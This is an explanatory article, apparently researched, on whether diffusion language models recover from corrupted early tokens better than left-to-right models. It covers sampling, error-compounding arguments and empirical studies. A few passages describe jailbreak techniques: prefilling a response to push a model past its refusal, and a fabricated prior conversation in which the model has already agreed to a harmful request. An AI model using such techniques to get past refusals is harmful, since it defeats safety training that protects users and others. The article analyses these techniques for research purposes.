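# Do diffusion language models recover from corrupted early tokens better than left-to-right models?

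## How do the two kinds of model generate text, and where can corruption enter?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. The text is divided into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Software generates text by choosing tokens according to the model's probabilities. Most language models work from left to right, adding one token at a time to the end of the text. A diffusion language model instead starts with a response of pure noise and turns it into readable text over a series of passes, called denoising steps. In each pass, it can use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it in.

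*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes mistakes in left-to-right text as permanent, so that an early one affects the rest of the output, and says that diffusion can correct earlier mistakes during generation. How far this holds depends on which diffusion procedure a model uses and where the wrong token is.

### Left-to-right generation

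A left-to-right (or autoregressive) model splits the probability of a whole sequence into one factor per token. For a sequence x of L tokens,

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The equation is the chain rule of probability and holds for any distribution over text. The modelling choice is to train a network to supply the factors in this order. Training minimises the negative log-probability of each token of real text given the tokens before it, averaged over positions (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). To generate text, the network computes a distribution for the next token, the software picks a token from it, and the network runs again on the lengthened text. No step deletes or replaces a token, so changing one later means generating the sequence again. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (Jin, Wang and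 colleagues, 2025) stresses this limit.

### Masked diffusion

Diffusion was adapted to text from image generation, where noise slightly changes every pixel at random. Tokens cannot be changed slightly, because no token is halfway between "tin" and "roof". Some systems instead add noise to the numerical vectors that represent tokens, but according to Jin and colleagues, most recent large systems replace tokens with a special mask symbol. In this approach, called masked diffusion, every position is either masked or visible.

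The standard example is LLaDA, an open model of 8 billion parameters that Nie, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). For each training text, the procedure draws a masking ratio t at random between 0 and 1 and masks every token independently with probability t. The network receives the partly masked text and predicts the original token at each masked position. Its loss is

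$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,:\,x_t^i=\mathrm{M}}\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right],$$

where x₀ is the original text, xₜ the masked version and M the mask symbol. The sum runs over masked positions only. Take the sentence "Rain fell on the tin roof", count each word as one token, and suppose that t is 0.5 and the draw hides "fell", "the" and "tin". The network gets "Rain □ on □ □ roof". The loss adds up the negative log-probabilities of the three hidden words and multiplies the total by 2, which is 1/t and compensates for how much of the text the draw hid. The visible words add nothing to the loss. They are also always the words of the original, so the network gets no practice in doubting a visible token.

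To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts with a response of preset length in which every position is masked. Each pass predicts all the masked positions, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. When a pass lowers the noise level from t to s, a masked position stays masked with probability s/t, and a visible token never changes. With six tokens and three passes, the noise levels are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so on average two tokens become visible per pass.

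Here is how each procedure might produce the rain sentence. The order shown for the diffusion model is only an example, and both models also have the prompt at every step.

| Pass | Left-to-right: tokens available | Token written | Masked diffusion: response going in | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Rain | □ □ □ □ □ □ | on, the |
| 2 | Rain | fell | □ □ on the □ □ | fell, roof |
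| 3 | Rain fell | on | □ fell on the □ roof | Rain, tin |
| 4 | Rain fell on | the | finished | |
| 5 | Rain fell on the | tin | | |
| 6 | Rain fell on the tin | roof | | |

The left-to-right model has to choose "tin" before "roof" has been written. The diffusion model chooses it with "roof" already in place, which is the advantage of two-sided context. However, the diffusion model predicts "rain" and "tin" in the same pass, and neither prediction takes the other into account. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example "she sell", an ungrammatical combination of words that could each come from a good sentence ("she sells" or "they sell"). This kind of self-made error is specific to parallel generation, because a left-to-right model always conditions on the token it has just written. Plain masked diffusion is especially prone to it when it produces many tokens per pass.

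### Committing, remasking and blocks

A token that is kept after a pass is committed, and later passes treat it as fixed. LLaDA usually chooses which tokens to keep by low-confidence remasking. At each masked position, the sampler records a confidence, which is the probability the network assigned to its predicted token, and then remasks the positions with the lowest confidence. The sampler copies tokens that were already visible and sets their confidence to 1, the maximum, so they are not remasked.

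The word "remasking" is misleading because the rule only selects among predictions the model has just made; the model does not reconsider its draft. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training masked diffusion models, makes the same observation about both of LLaDA's rules, one of which remasks low-confidence predictions and the other random ones. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes a filled mask as "locked in" even if the surrounding context changes. Jin and colleagues' description of diffusion as treating the entire sequence as mutable throughout denoising therefore fits LLaDA's standard sampler only for positions that are still blank. An early wrong token stays in the text, much as it would in a left-to-right model. Some newer samplers add a step that turns committed tokens back into masks.

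LLaDA can also divide a long response into blocks and finish them from left to right, using diffusion only inside each block. If the rain sentence were split into two blocks of three words, the model would finish "Rain fell on" before producing any of "the tin roof", so it could not use "roof" to predict "fell". Smaller blocks make the process more like left-to-right generation. Kuleshov and colleagues describe block-by-block decoding as the mainstream way to produce text of variable length, and list block sizes of 16 tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron diffusion models, 32 for the LLaDA family and 256 for Google's DiffusionGemma.

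### Uniform diffusion

The main alternative to masking replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. Generation then starts from random tokens (for the rain sentence, perhaps "ledger blue of seven roof quickly"). The input doesn't mark which tokens are noise, so any token may be wrong, and the model can change any of them.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a model that generates text in 256-token blocks, each called a canvas. The training loss covers every position in a canvas, including those the noise left unchanged, so the network learns to keep correct tokens as well as replace wrong ones. During generation, each pass ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the network is. The sampler accepts tokens from the most certain position onwards until a small entropy budget runs out, then fills all other positions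 with new random tokens. A token accepted in one pass can be replaced in the next. The sampler allows up to 48 passes per canvas and uses about 12 on average.

There is some evidence that this freedom to revise accepted tokens helps preserve output quality. In a simulation on DiffusionGemma, *RES* (2026) froze each token as soon as the sampler accepted it. As the entropy budget grew and the sampler accepted tokens more readily, output quality fell much faster with freezing than without. However, the simulation tested tokens that the model itself accepted too early, not errors that someone inserted deliberately.

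DiffusionGemma also cannot revise a canvas after finishing it. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes tokens in finished canvases as "permanently frozen", and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) explains that the software appends the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one. Any error left in the finished canvas therefore becomes part of the prompt, just like an error in the user's question.

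Kuleshov and colleagues report that masked diffusion models typically train faster and fit text more closely than uniform-noise models, but that uniform-noise models have built-in error correction.

### Where a wrong token can come from

A corrupted token is a visible token that differs from the correct one. It can enter in three places, which the two kinds of model treat differently.

Corruption can enter through the prompt, where a user may mistype a word or an attacker may add a string of characters designed to disrupt the model. Denoising does not remove these errors, because it does not act on the prompt. When Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA to follow instructions, they left the prompt unchanged and masked only the response. At generation time the sampler feeds the same prompt into every pass, so a misspelt word stays misspelt throughout. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025)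 likewise applied noise only to the response when they fine-tuned Dream, the other open masked model common in robustness tests.

LLaDA's attention runs in both directions over the prompt and response together, so its internal representation of a word in the prompt may change as the response fills in. DiffusionGemma encodes the prompt once, from left to right, and its representation of the prompt never takes the canvas into account.

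Corruption can enter through the model's own early output, when the model picks a wrong token and later predictions build on it. A left-to-right model cannot remove the token, and a masked diffusion model with the standard sampler cannot remove it once committed. A uniform diffusion model can replace the token until the canvas is finished.

Many systems let a user or developer prefill a response, which means writing its opening tokens for the model to continue from. Prefilling has harmless uses, such as forcing an output format, but it can also push a model past a refusal. A left-to-right model treats the supplied tokens like any it wrote itself. LLaDA's sampler does too, because it assigns confidence 1 to every token that is not a mask. With a uniform model, the result should depend on whether the supplied tokens go into the fixed context or onto the canvas, where the sampler may overwrite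 them. Diffusion models can also fill gaps in any order, so someone can supply tokens in the middle or at the end of a response as well as at the start.

"Early" can refer to a token's position in the text or to the step at which the model chooses it. The two coincide in left-to-right generation, where the model chooses tokens in reading order. In the diffusion column of the table above, "Rain" is first in the sentence but is filled in during the last pass, while "on" and "the", in the middle of the sentence, are filled in first. If the model had wrongly committed to "under" instead of "on" in that first pass, the error would have influenced every later choice, including the words to its left. Block-by-block decoding partly restores the match between position and step, because the model generates the blocks in reading order. In a diffusion model, corrupting the first few words of a response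 may therefore test something quite different from corrupting the first few denoising decisions.

Recovery can also mean either tolerance or repair. Tolerance means producing good output despite a corrupted token, as when a model answers "Paris" to a question about the "captial" of France. Repair means replacing the corrupted token, as when a draft contains "Lyon" and a later pass changes it to "Paris". Within a single run, a left-to-right model can only tolerate a corrupted token. It may write "Lyon, or rather Paris", which helps the reader, but "Lyon" remains in the text. If the corrupted token is in the prompt, both kinds of model can only tolerate it.

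### The models

Most published tests use LLaDA and Dream, which were trained differently. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses. Ye and colleagues built Dream, which has 7 billion parameters, by starting from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model, and continuing with 580 billion tokens of masked diffusion training. Like Qwen2.5, Dream uses the internal state at one position to predict the token at the next.

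These training histories affect any comparison. Qwen2.5 7B is the closest left-to-right match for Dream because the two share a network design and starting weights, though Dream was then trained further on different data. No public model matches LLaDA as closely. It is usually compared with Meta's LLaMA3 8B, which is similar in size but was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The instruction-following version of LLaMA3 also went through reinforcement learning, which Nie and colleagues did not apply to LLaDA. A difference in robustness between LLaDA and LLaMA3 could therefore come from the data or the later training as easily as from the way they generate text.

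Newer systems allow cleaner comparisons because the same network can run both procedures. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4, a left-to-right model, and it can still generate from left to right with only a small loss in performance. It has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any token. SiliconANGLE's *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (2026) dates it to 10 June 2026. NVIDIA's Nemotron diffusion models, which use masks, offer a similar choice.

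Commercial diffusion models are harder to classify. Google showed Gemini Diffusion as an experimental demo in May 2025. *Gemini Diffusion is our new experimental research model* (2025) describes it as converting random noise into text or code, but does not specify whether the noise consists of masks or random tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* page advertises error correction during generation. Inception, a company that sells diffusion models, released Mercury 2 in February 2026. In *Introducing Mercury 2*, Ermon compares it to an editor revising a full draft at once, and left-to-right models to a typewriter. Mercury 3 followed on 19 October 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and has better benchmark results than the small, fast models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Neither Mercury launch post names a noise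 type, so the editor comparison does not establish whether Mercury can change a word after filling it in.

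## Why would denoising recover where left-to-right generation cannot, and what does the argument assume?

Ermon's comparison of an editor with a typewriter is a recent version of an older argument. Zou, Kim and Kang (2023), in *A Survey of Diffusion Models in Natural Language Processing*, compared diffusion with left-to-right models and listed "robustness to input corruption" among its advantages. They reasoned that a denoising model learns to reconstruct clean text from noisy text, which should help it handle errors in its input. A left-to-right model is not trained to do this and cannot revise earlier parts of its output.

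The survey calls these advantages empirical, but its entry on robustness gives no measurement and cites no experiment. The models it covers were also small, and the largest size it lists is 1.3 billion parameters. The argument also depends on where the corrupted text is. When Multinomial Diffusion, an early model in the survey, was used for spell-checking, the misspelt text was the noisy sequence, so the model denoised it directly. DiffuSeq, which the survey describes as a model for tasks such as paraphrasing, adds noise only to the target text. A typo in the source is therefore outside the part that the model denoises, as is a typo in a prompt to LLaDA.

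The same reasoning extends to safety. Suppose an attacker shows a model a made-up conversation in which it has already agreed to a harmful request. A left-to-right model writes each token as a continuation of that conversation and of its answer so far, so if the answer starts by complying, the rest is more likely to comply too. A diffusion model works on the whole answer at once, so it could in principle correct the draft at any step if parts of it conflict with each other or with the refusals the model learned in training. This is a hypothesis about what the architecture allows. The made-up conversation also stays in the prompt for both kinds of model.

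The argument claims that errors build up in left-to-right text and that denoising removes them. Both claims have mathematical versions, and the key step in each is an assumption about recovery.

### Compounding errors

The first claim usually rests on a short calculation associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Let e be the probability that a new token takes the text out of the set of acceptable answers, and suppose that no later token can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then acceptable with probability

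$$P(\text{acceptable})=(1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 tokens, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 500 tokens it is below 0.01. Cutting the error rate to 0.001 delays the decline, but the probability still falls to about 0.37 by 1,000 tokens.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the calculation to a 2022 position paper by LeCun and identifies three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption". In that interview, he proposes to address the problem with a system that plans its answer in an abstract representation and then passes the plan to a simple left-to-right decoder, rather than with diffusion over tokens.

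The formula can hold even when one error makes others more likely. By the chain rule, the probability of generating n tokens without an error is the product of each token's probability of being right, given that all earlier tokens were right. The formula therefore holds if e is the chance that a token is wrong when all earlier tokens are right. If e is instead the overall share of wrong tokens, and those tokens come in clusters, first errors are rarer than e and 37% is too low.

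Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, also dispute the assumption of a constant error rate. They argue that errors concentrate in key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, which make up roughly 5 to 10% of the text, while the rest become easier to predict as context accumulates. But concentration alone doesn't help. If errors can occur in only 9 of 100 tokens, and the expected number of errors is still one, each key token has an error rate of about 0.11. The chance of a fully correct text is then 0.35, slightly lower than if the error rate were the same for every token. Arbuzov and colleagues predict an improvement because they also hypothesize that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. They don't test this directly, and it is hard to reconcile with their description of the key-token share as stable, since a stable share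 means that the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the text.

Allowing recovery changes the result much more. Suppose that at each token, text that is on track goes off track with probability e, and text that is off track returns with probability r. If bₙ is the probability of being off track after n tokens, then

$$b_{n+1}=(1-r)\,b_n+e\,(1-b_n),$$

which settles at e/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the long-run share of bad states is 0.01/0.21, or about 5%, however long the text becomes. A lapse lasts five tokens on average. Even weak recovery puts a ceiling on the damage: at r = 0.01 the bad share levels off at one half, whereas at r = 0 it climbs towards 1.

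In this two-state model, 37% is still the chance that the text never goes off track in 100 tokens, while about 95% is the chance that it is on track at the end. Which figure matters depends on the task, since one wrong character ruins a password but a later line can correct a mistake in a worked solution. The LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a reply to LeCun, argues that a model writing out its reasoning can revise a wrong estimate and reach the correct answer, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise.

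A model can also recover with outside help. Miranda's example is a program that checks each step of a proof and lets the model retry when a step fails. That would help a left-to-right model without changing how it generates text, so a fair comparison has to give both kinds of model the same help.

Some theoretical work rules out recovery by assumption. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) studies how output quality declines in left-to-right generation, and one of its conditions is that extending two sequences never brings them closer together: d([u z], [v z′]) ≥ d(u, v), where u and v are the sequences so far, z and z′ are their next tokens, and d is the distance between them. This is reasonable if d counts wrong tokens, but it fails if d depends on the final answer, because when the correct answer is Paris, "Lyon, or rather Paris" ends closer to it than "Lyon" does.

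The two-state model could also be too optimistic, because it gives off-track text the same chance of returning no matter how many errors have accumulated. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a case in which every earlier error raises the current failure rate. The rate at step t is then roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate with no earlier errors and c is the strength of the effect. If q is 0.01 and c is 0.02, the failure rate at step 100 is about 7%. The paper doesn't estimate q or c from data, so this example shows only how quickly a small effect could grow. Experiments are needed to determine whether real left-to-right models behave more like the recovering chain or the worsening one.

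### The formal argument for denoising

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, give a formal version of the second claim, that denoising removes errors. They number the denoising steps downwards, from T at the start to 0 at the end, and write xₜ for the state of the response at step t. They then pick out a set S of safe responses and define the distance to it as the probability of being outside it:

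$$D(x_t,S)=1-\Pr[x_t\in S].$$

A distance of 0 means that the response is certainly safe, and a distance of 1 that it is certainly not. Their central assumption, which they call stepwise reduction, is that each denoising step multiplies the distance by a factor below 1, or by something smaller still:

$$D(x_{t-1},S)\le\alpha_t\,D(x_t,S),\qquad 0\le\alpha_t<1.$$

Now suppose an attack disturbs the response at step t\*, leaving it at a distance of at most δ. Applying the assumption once for each remaining step gives

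$$D(x_0,S)\le\delta\prod_{t=1}^{t^*}\alpha_t.$$

If the product is small enough, the final response is almost certainly safe. An early disturbance leaves more steps to correct it, whereas the usual worry about left-to-right text is that an early error can do the most harm because more text follows it.

How small the product gets depends on its factors. The main experiments by He and colleagues used 32 denoising steps, so the table applies the bound for 32 steps and for 320, starting from the worst-case distance of 1.

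| Factor at each step | Distance left after 32 steps | Distance left after 320 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − 1/(t + 1)² | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last row meets the assumption, since every factor is below 1. But the factors approach 1 so quickly that their product never falls below one half. Each factor equals t(t + 2)/(t + 1)², and the product of the first n is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which is more than one half for every n. He and colleagues write that denoising attenuates a disturbance exponentially. That would follow if all the factors stayed below some fixed number less than 1, which is a stronger condition than the one they state.

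The proof applies the assumption repeatedly, so its conclusion depends on whether the assumption is true. He et al. support the assumption with an analogy from physics, in which denoising moves a response towards the regions that safety training has made probable. They also estimate the distance during denoising and find that it falls under several attacks but stays high under another.

The definition of distance is also a problem. For their analysis, He and colleagues take S to be the set of sequences made up entirely of tokens from a "safe" dictionary, which they call a crude approximation. In masked diffusion, an unfinished response still contains masks. If masks do not count as safe tokens, every unfinished response has a distance of 1, so the distance cannot shrink until the last mask is gone. If they do, the blank response has a distance of 0, and the distance can only grow from there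 because the standard sampler never removes a committed token. In both cases, stepwise reduction fails if there is any chance of committing an unsafe token.

If the distance at step t is instead defined as the probability that the finished response will be unsafe, its average over runs is the same at every step, because it always equals the share of runs that end with an unsafe response. The factor is then exactly 1. The share of unsafe text in the model's provisional predictions can fall during denoising, but the sampler masks many of those predictions again before they become part of the response. A drop in that share shows only that early predictions were a poor guide to the final response, not that the model repaired a response that had become unsafe.

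The bound also treats an attack as a single disturbance followed by undisturbed steps, but an adversarial prompt is present at every step. If each step shrinks the distance by a factor α and the prompt adds back an amount b, the bound settles at b/(1 − α) rather than at zero. With α = 0.9 and b = 0.01, it settles at 0.1, and extra denoising steps do not lower it further.

The two-state model of left-to-right text uses the same arithmetic, so the formula isn't specific to diffusion. If no new errors occur, the bad share is multiplied by 1 − r with each token (0.8 in the example), and tokens take the place of denoising steps. The usual comparison sets r to zero for left-to-right models and α below 1 for diffusion models, so it assumes the difference from the start. A left-to-right model may even get more chances to recover. He and colleagues generated up to 128 tokens in 32 steps, while a left-to-right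 model would need 128 passes for the same length.

### What recovery requires

For a diffusion model to have a useful recovery rate, several things have to be true:

- The model can change the corrupted token, or at least give it little weight.
- The model has learned that visible tokens may be wrong.
- There is enough clean context to show what the right token would be.
- Later steps do not build on the error before something corrects it.

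*Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) lists LLaDA and Dream among the models with no stage for correcting visible tokens. These models can recover from a committed error only by giving it little weight or working around it in the remaining text, and a left-to-right model can do both. Diffusion adds another way to recover only when the sampler can remask or overwrite visible tokens.

That ability is of little use unless the network can identify which tokens are likely to be wrong. Masked training doesn't teach it to do this, except through whatever typos and mistakes the training texts already contain. Training with random tokens does better, but *Targeted Remasking* (2026) points out that a model's own errors look nothing like random noise. In its example, a text about a landmark in France, replacing "France" with "banana" makes the model's prediction uncertain, with a probability of only 0.33 on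 "Eiffel", while replacing it with "Japan" produces a confident wrong answer, with 0.91 on "Tokyo".

A short calculation shows why plausible errors are hard to detect. Suppose that training noise replaces 10% of tokens with random ones from a vocabulary of 100,000, and that the surrounding text makes "Japan" 1% likely in its position. The probability that "Japan" appears there as the genuine token is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability that noise put it there is 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001. A model that had learned this noise perfectly would therefore assign odds of 9,000 to 1 that "Japan" was genuine. If the context makes "banana" only one in a billion likely, the same calculation gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 that "banana" is noise.

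So a perfectly trained model can be excellent at removing random tokens and still leave a plausible mistake in place. It is more likely to detect the mistake if its training errors resemble real ones. If one training error in ten at that position produced "Japan", the error explanation would have probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the model would assign it a slightly higher probability than the explanation that "Japan" is genuine. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) similarly criticizes methods that build correction into the diffusion process for training on errors that are much easier to identify than the subtle, plausible ones a model makes during generation.

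The advantage people most often claim for diffusion is clean context, but this is missing at the start. On the first pass the whole response is blank, so the model must predict every position from the prompt alone. Choosing the most confident predictions first reduces the risk of error, since some words are easy to guess from the prompt. But the earliest decisions still have the least evidence behind them, and they influence all the later ones. *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (Sheriff, 2026) lists ways of avoiding this context-free first step as a problem for future work.

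Sheriff also measured how far context reaches in MDLM, an earlier masked diffusion model. He kept the visible tokens within a certain distance of a masked position and replaced those farther away with text from an unrelated document. He then recorded how much the model's prediction for that position changed, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap with the original prediction). The average change fell by a factor of about 2.7 for every 26 tokens of distance at short range, and more slowly after that. But some predictions changed far more than the average. Even when the nearest 64 tokens on each side were left alone, one prediction in twenty changed by 0.72 or more.

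A distant error usually does little harm, so a model may tolerate it without doing anything special. In a minority of cases, though, distant text can nearly determine the prediction, and an error there could be very damaging. Distant clean text likewise helps correct a nearby mistake only occasionally. Sheriff replaced all the distant text at once, so a single wrong token would probably have a smaller effect.

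There is a further problem with how models learn to use context on the right. *Conditional Inference Mismatch in Structured Diffusion Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compares the task that diffusion models train on with the one that users give them. In training, a model often fills a gap with real text on both sides. In use, it has to continue from a prompt while the future text does not yet exist. Predicting a token xᵢ from the text before it means averaging over every possible future f:

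$$p(x_i\mid\text{prefix})=\sum_{f}p(f\mid\text{prefix})\;p(x_i\mid\text{prefix},f).$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 and only ten later tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations to average over. In training, the model mostly learns the last term, which is the prediction when some of the later tokens are known. This is easier than predicting with none of them known, and the paper calls the difference in uncertainty an entropy gap. In the rain sentence from earlier, "tin" is much easier to guess once "roof" is visible.

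Random masking rarely produces the second kind of case, in which the opening of a text is visible and the rest is masked. A model faces this case when someone has written the opening of its response and left the rest blank. Under LLaDA's training procedure, a 20-token text has exactly its first ten tokens visible and its last ten masked about once in 3.9 million draws. The network can generalise from other masking patterns, so it won't necessarily do badly, but it has had little direct training on this one.

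Repeated denoising approximates the averaging. According to the ICML paper, it can also amplify uncertainty, because the model conditions on later text that it generated itself. If the model wrongly commits to "roof", it assigns a high probability to "tin" in the position before it, and the error spreads to the left through two-sided context. The paper's partial remedy is to mask later positions more often in training, so that the model learns to predict later text from cleaner earlier text. This restores some of the left-to-right bias that diffusion was supposed to remove. A companion paper, *Objective-Induced Conditional Mismatch in Sequence Diffusion Models*, reports that the masking change improves predictions from preceding context in controlled tests.

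Diffusion models, like left-to-right models, can therefore build on their own errors. Researchers call this general problem exposure bias, where a model trains on correct text but has to work from its own imperfect output. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) cites a proof that, under mild assumptions, error must accumulate over the sampling steps of an imperfect diffusion model. The proof comes from broader research on diffusion rather than from work on large language models, but it contradicts the idea that more denoising steps must remove errors.

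Two-sided attention may make a wrong token harder to correct. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) argues that in a left-to-right model, a token's confidence stays fixed once the model writes it, because only later positions use that token as context. In a diffusion model, the wrong token's position also attends to text generated after it. As the surrounding words adapt to the error, the model can become more confident in it. For example, if a draft about France contains "Japan" by mistake and the next passes add "Tokyo" and "yen" nearby, "Japan" then fits its surroundings well. A sampler that revises low-confidence tokens would need to catch the error early, when there is little context to show that it is wrong.

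Some evidence suggests that early problems persist through denoising. In *Measuring and Reducing Train–Inference Mismatch in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Coquet, Pimentel and colleagues trained small classifiers on a diffusion model's internal states to estimate how far the partly denoised text had drifted from the kind of text used in training. Scores from early in the process predicted the quality of the finished text. If later steps reliably repaired early damage, those scores should have had little predictive value. Using the same scores to steer generation improved quality for a given amount of computation, which suggests that the drift can be corrected but that ordinary denoising leaves much of it in place.

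## Do left-to-right models really fail to recover from a corrupted beginning?

People usually expect left-to-right models to fail because of exposure bias, the gap between training on correct text and generating from imperfect output. In these models, it comes from teacher forcing, which means that the prefix (the text the model continues from) is always real text during training. Suppose the real text is "Rain fell on the tin", but the model would have guessed "slate" as the last word. During training, it still predicts the next word from the prefix ending in "tin", whereas during generation it has to continue from "slate".

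The claim is that the mismatch makes the output worse and that the damage grows with length. Only growing damage would keep a model from recovering from a corrupted beginning. Researchers designed many alternatives to teacher forcing to avoid this problem, though they had little evidence of how large it was.

### The first direct measurements

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues tested whether errors accumulate when a left-to-right model generates text. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia text and had it continue articles from four kinds of prefix: real text, text generated by the model, real text with the words shuffled, and random words from the vocabulary. If errors accumulate, real prefixes should produce much better continuations than the model's own, and shuffled and random prefixes should produce nonsense.

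The researchers saw no noticeable difference between continuations of real and self-generated prefixes. Shuffled prefixes still led to fairly good text. Even random words led to recognisable phrases, though one continuation implausibly had a politician dying of "mild cancer of the left foot".

They then measured the effect as a ratio:

$$\text{EB-M}=\frac{\text{score of the continuation after a real prefix}}{\text{score of the continuation after the prefix being tested}}.$$

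The table gives the ratios for BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. A ratio of 1 means the tested prefix does no harm, and 1.10 means the score is 10% higher with a real prefix than with the tested one. Each trial used a 20-token prompt from a real article, followed by the prefix and a 20-token continuation.

| Prefix length in tokens | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
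|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 0.998 | 1.001 |
| Shuffled real text | 1.059 | 1.070 | 1.082 | 1.093 | 1.102 |

For the model's own text, the ratio stays near 1 and doesn't rise with length. The shuffled row shows that this measure can detect damage. Four other scores gave ratios of at most 1.008. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave an average of 3.61 to continuations of real 60-token prefixes and 3.59 to continuations of model-written ones.

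In another experiment, the model wrote a stretch of text after the shuffled prefix before scoring began. The longer this stretch, the closer the ratio came to 1. As the model's own, cleaner text accumulated, the corruption mattered less. He, Zhang and colleagues called this self-recovery. In the two-state model described earlier, it means the return rate r is above zero for a language model that never deletes anything.

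These results show only that the model recovered fluency, because BLEU compares a continuation with Wikipedia text in general, and a continuation can score well without fitting its own prefix. The researchers acknowledged that a model that ignored context when choosing words would pass their test. They added a second measure, which compares the model's next-word probabilities with those of a larger model used as a stand-in for real text. By this measure, self-generated prefixes again did little harm, with ratios of about 1.01 to 1.03, but shuffled prefixes gave a ratio of nearly 1.9.

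The models were also tiny by current standards, had no instruction training and wrote passages with no right answer. The results are good evidence that left-to-right generation doesn't inevitably degenerate into gibberish, but they cannot show whether a current model that makes a false statement in its first line will still reach the right conclusion. A stronger model uses its context more fully, which could help it detect the mistake or make it follow the mistake more closely.

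Exposure bias can also be worse outside ordinary text. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable loss of quality when a model generates audio tokens from its own earlier predictions instead of the true tokens. The loss was larger when the model predicted several tokens in parallel at each time step, since any of them could be wrong. Diffusion models also predict tokens in parallel.

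### When earlier errors lead to new ones

The evidence is less reassuring for tasks with a right answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They checked only whether the new total followed from the previous one, so carrying an old mistake forward didn't count as a new error.

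Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect with an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose. This resembles the worsening chain from the theoretical work, in which each error makes the next more likely. The researchers suggest that the effect comes from the basic training objective, because another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a conversation full of wrong answers.

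The exception was a group of Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, so they may have avoided the errors by not using those answers.

Commercial models can fail in the same way, though to different degrees. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on spatial reasoning problems with and without two earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, accuracy without the wrong answers was a poor predictor of accuracy with them (rank correlation 0.13). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73.

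### Correcting a mistake without deleting it

A left-to-right model can recover from a wrong statement by overriding it in a later one. In an example from *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the model has to calculate a worker's pay for 45 hours, at $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that for overtime. The researchers changed the overtime multiplier in the model's half-written solution to 1.5. LLaMA 3.3 70B continued with an overtime wage of $15, then wrote that the multiplier in the problem is 1.2, not 1.5, and changed the wage to $12.

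The wrong rate stays in the text, but the model also conditions on the original question. Once it has written the correction, every later token is conditioned on that too, so the model can tolerate the error and answer $460 instead of $475 without repairing the wrong rate.

To measure how often this happens, Silver and colleagues had seven models write the first 100 tokens of solutions to school-level maths word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH-500. Another model then inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a swapped operator, and the original model continued the solution.

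| Model | GSM8K, no slip | GSM8K, with slip | MATH-500, no slip | MATH-500, with slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
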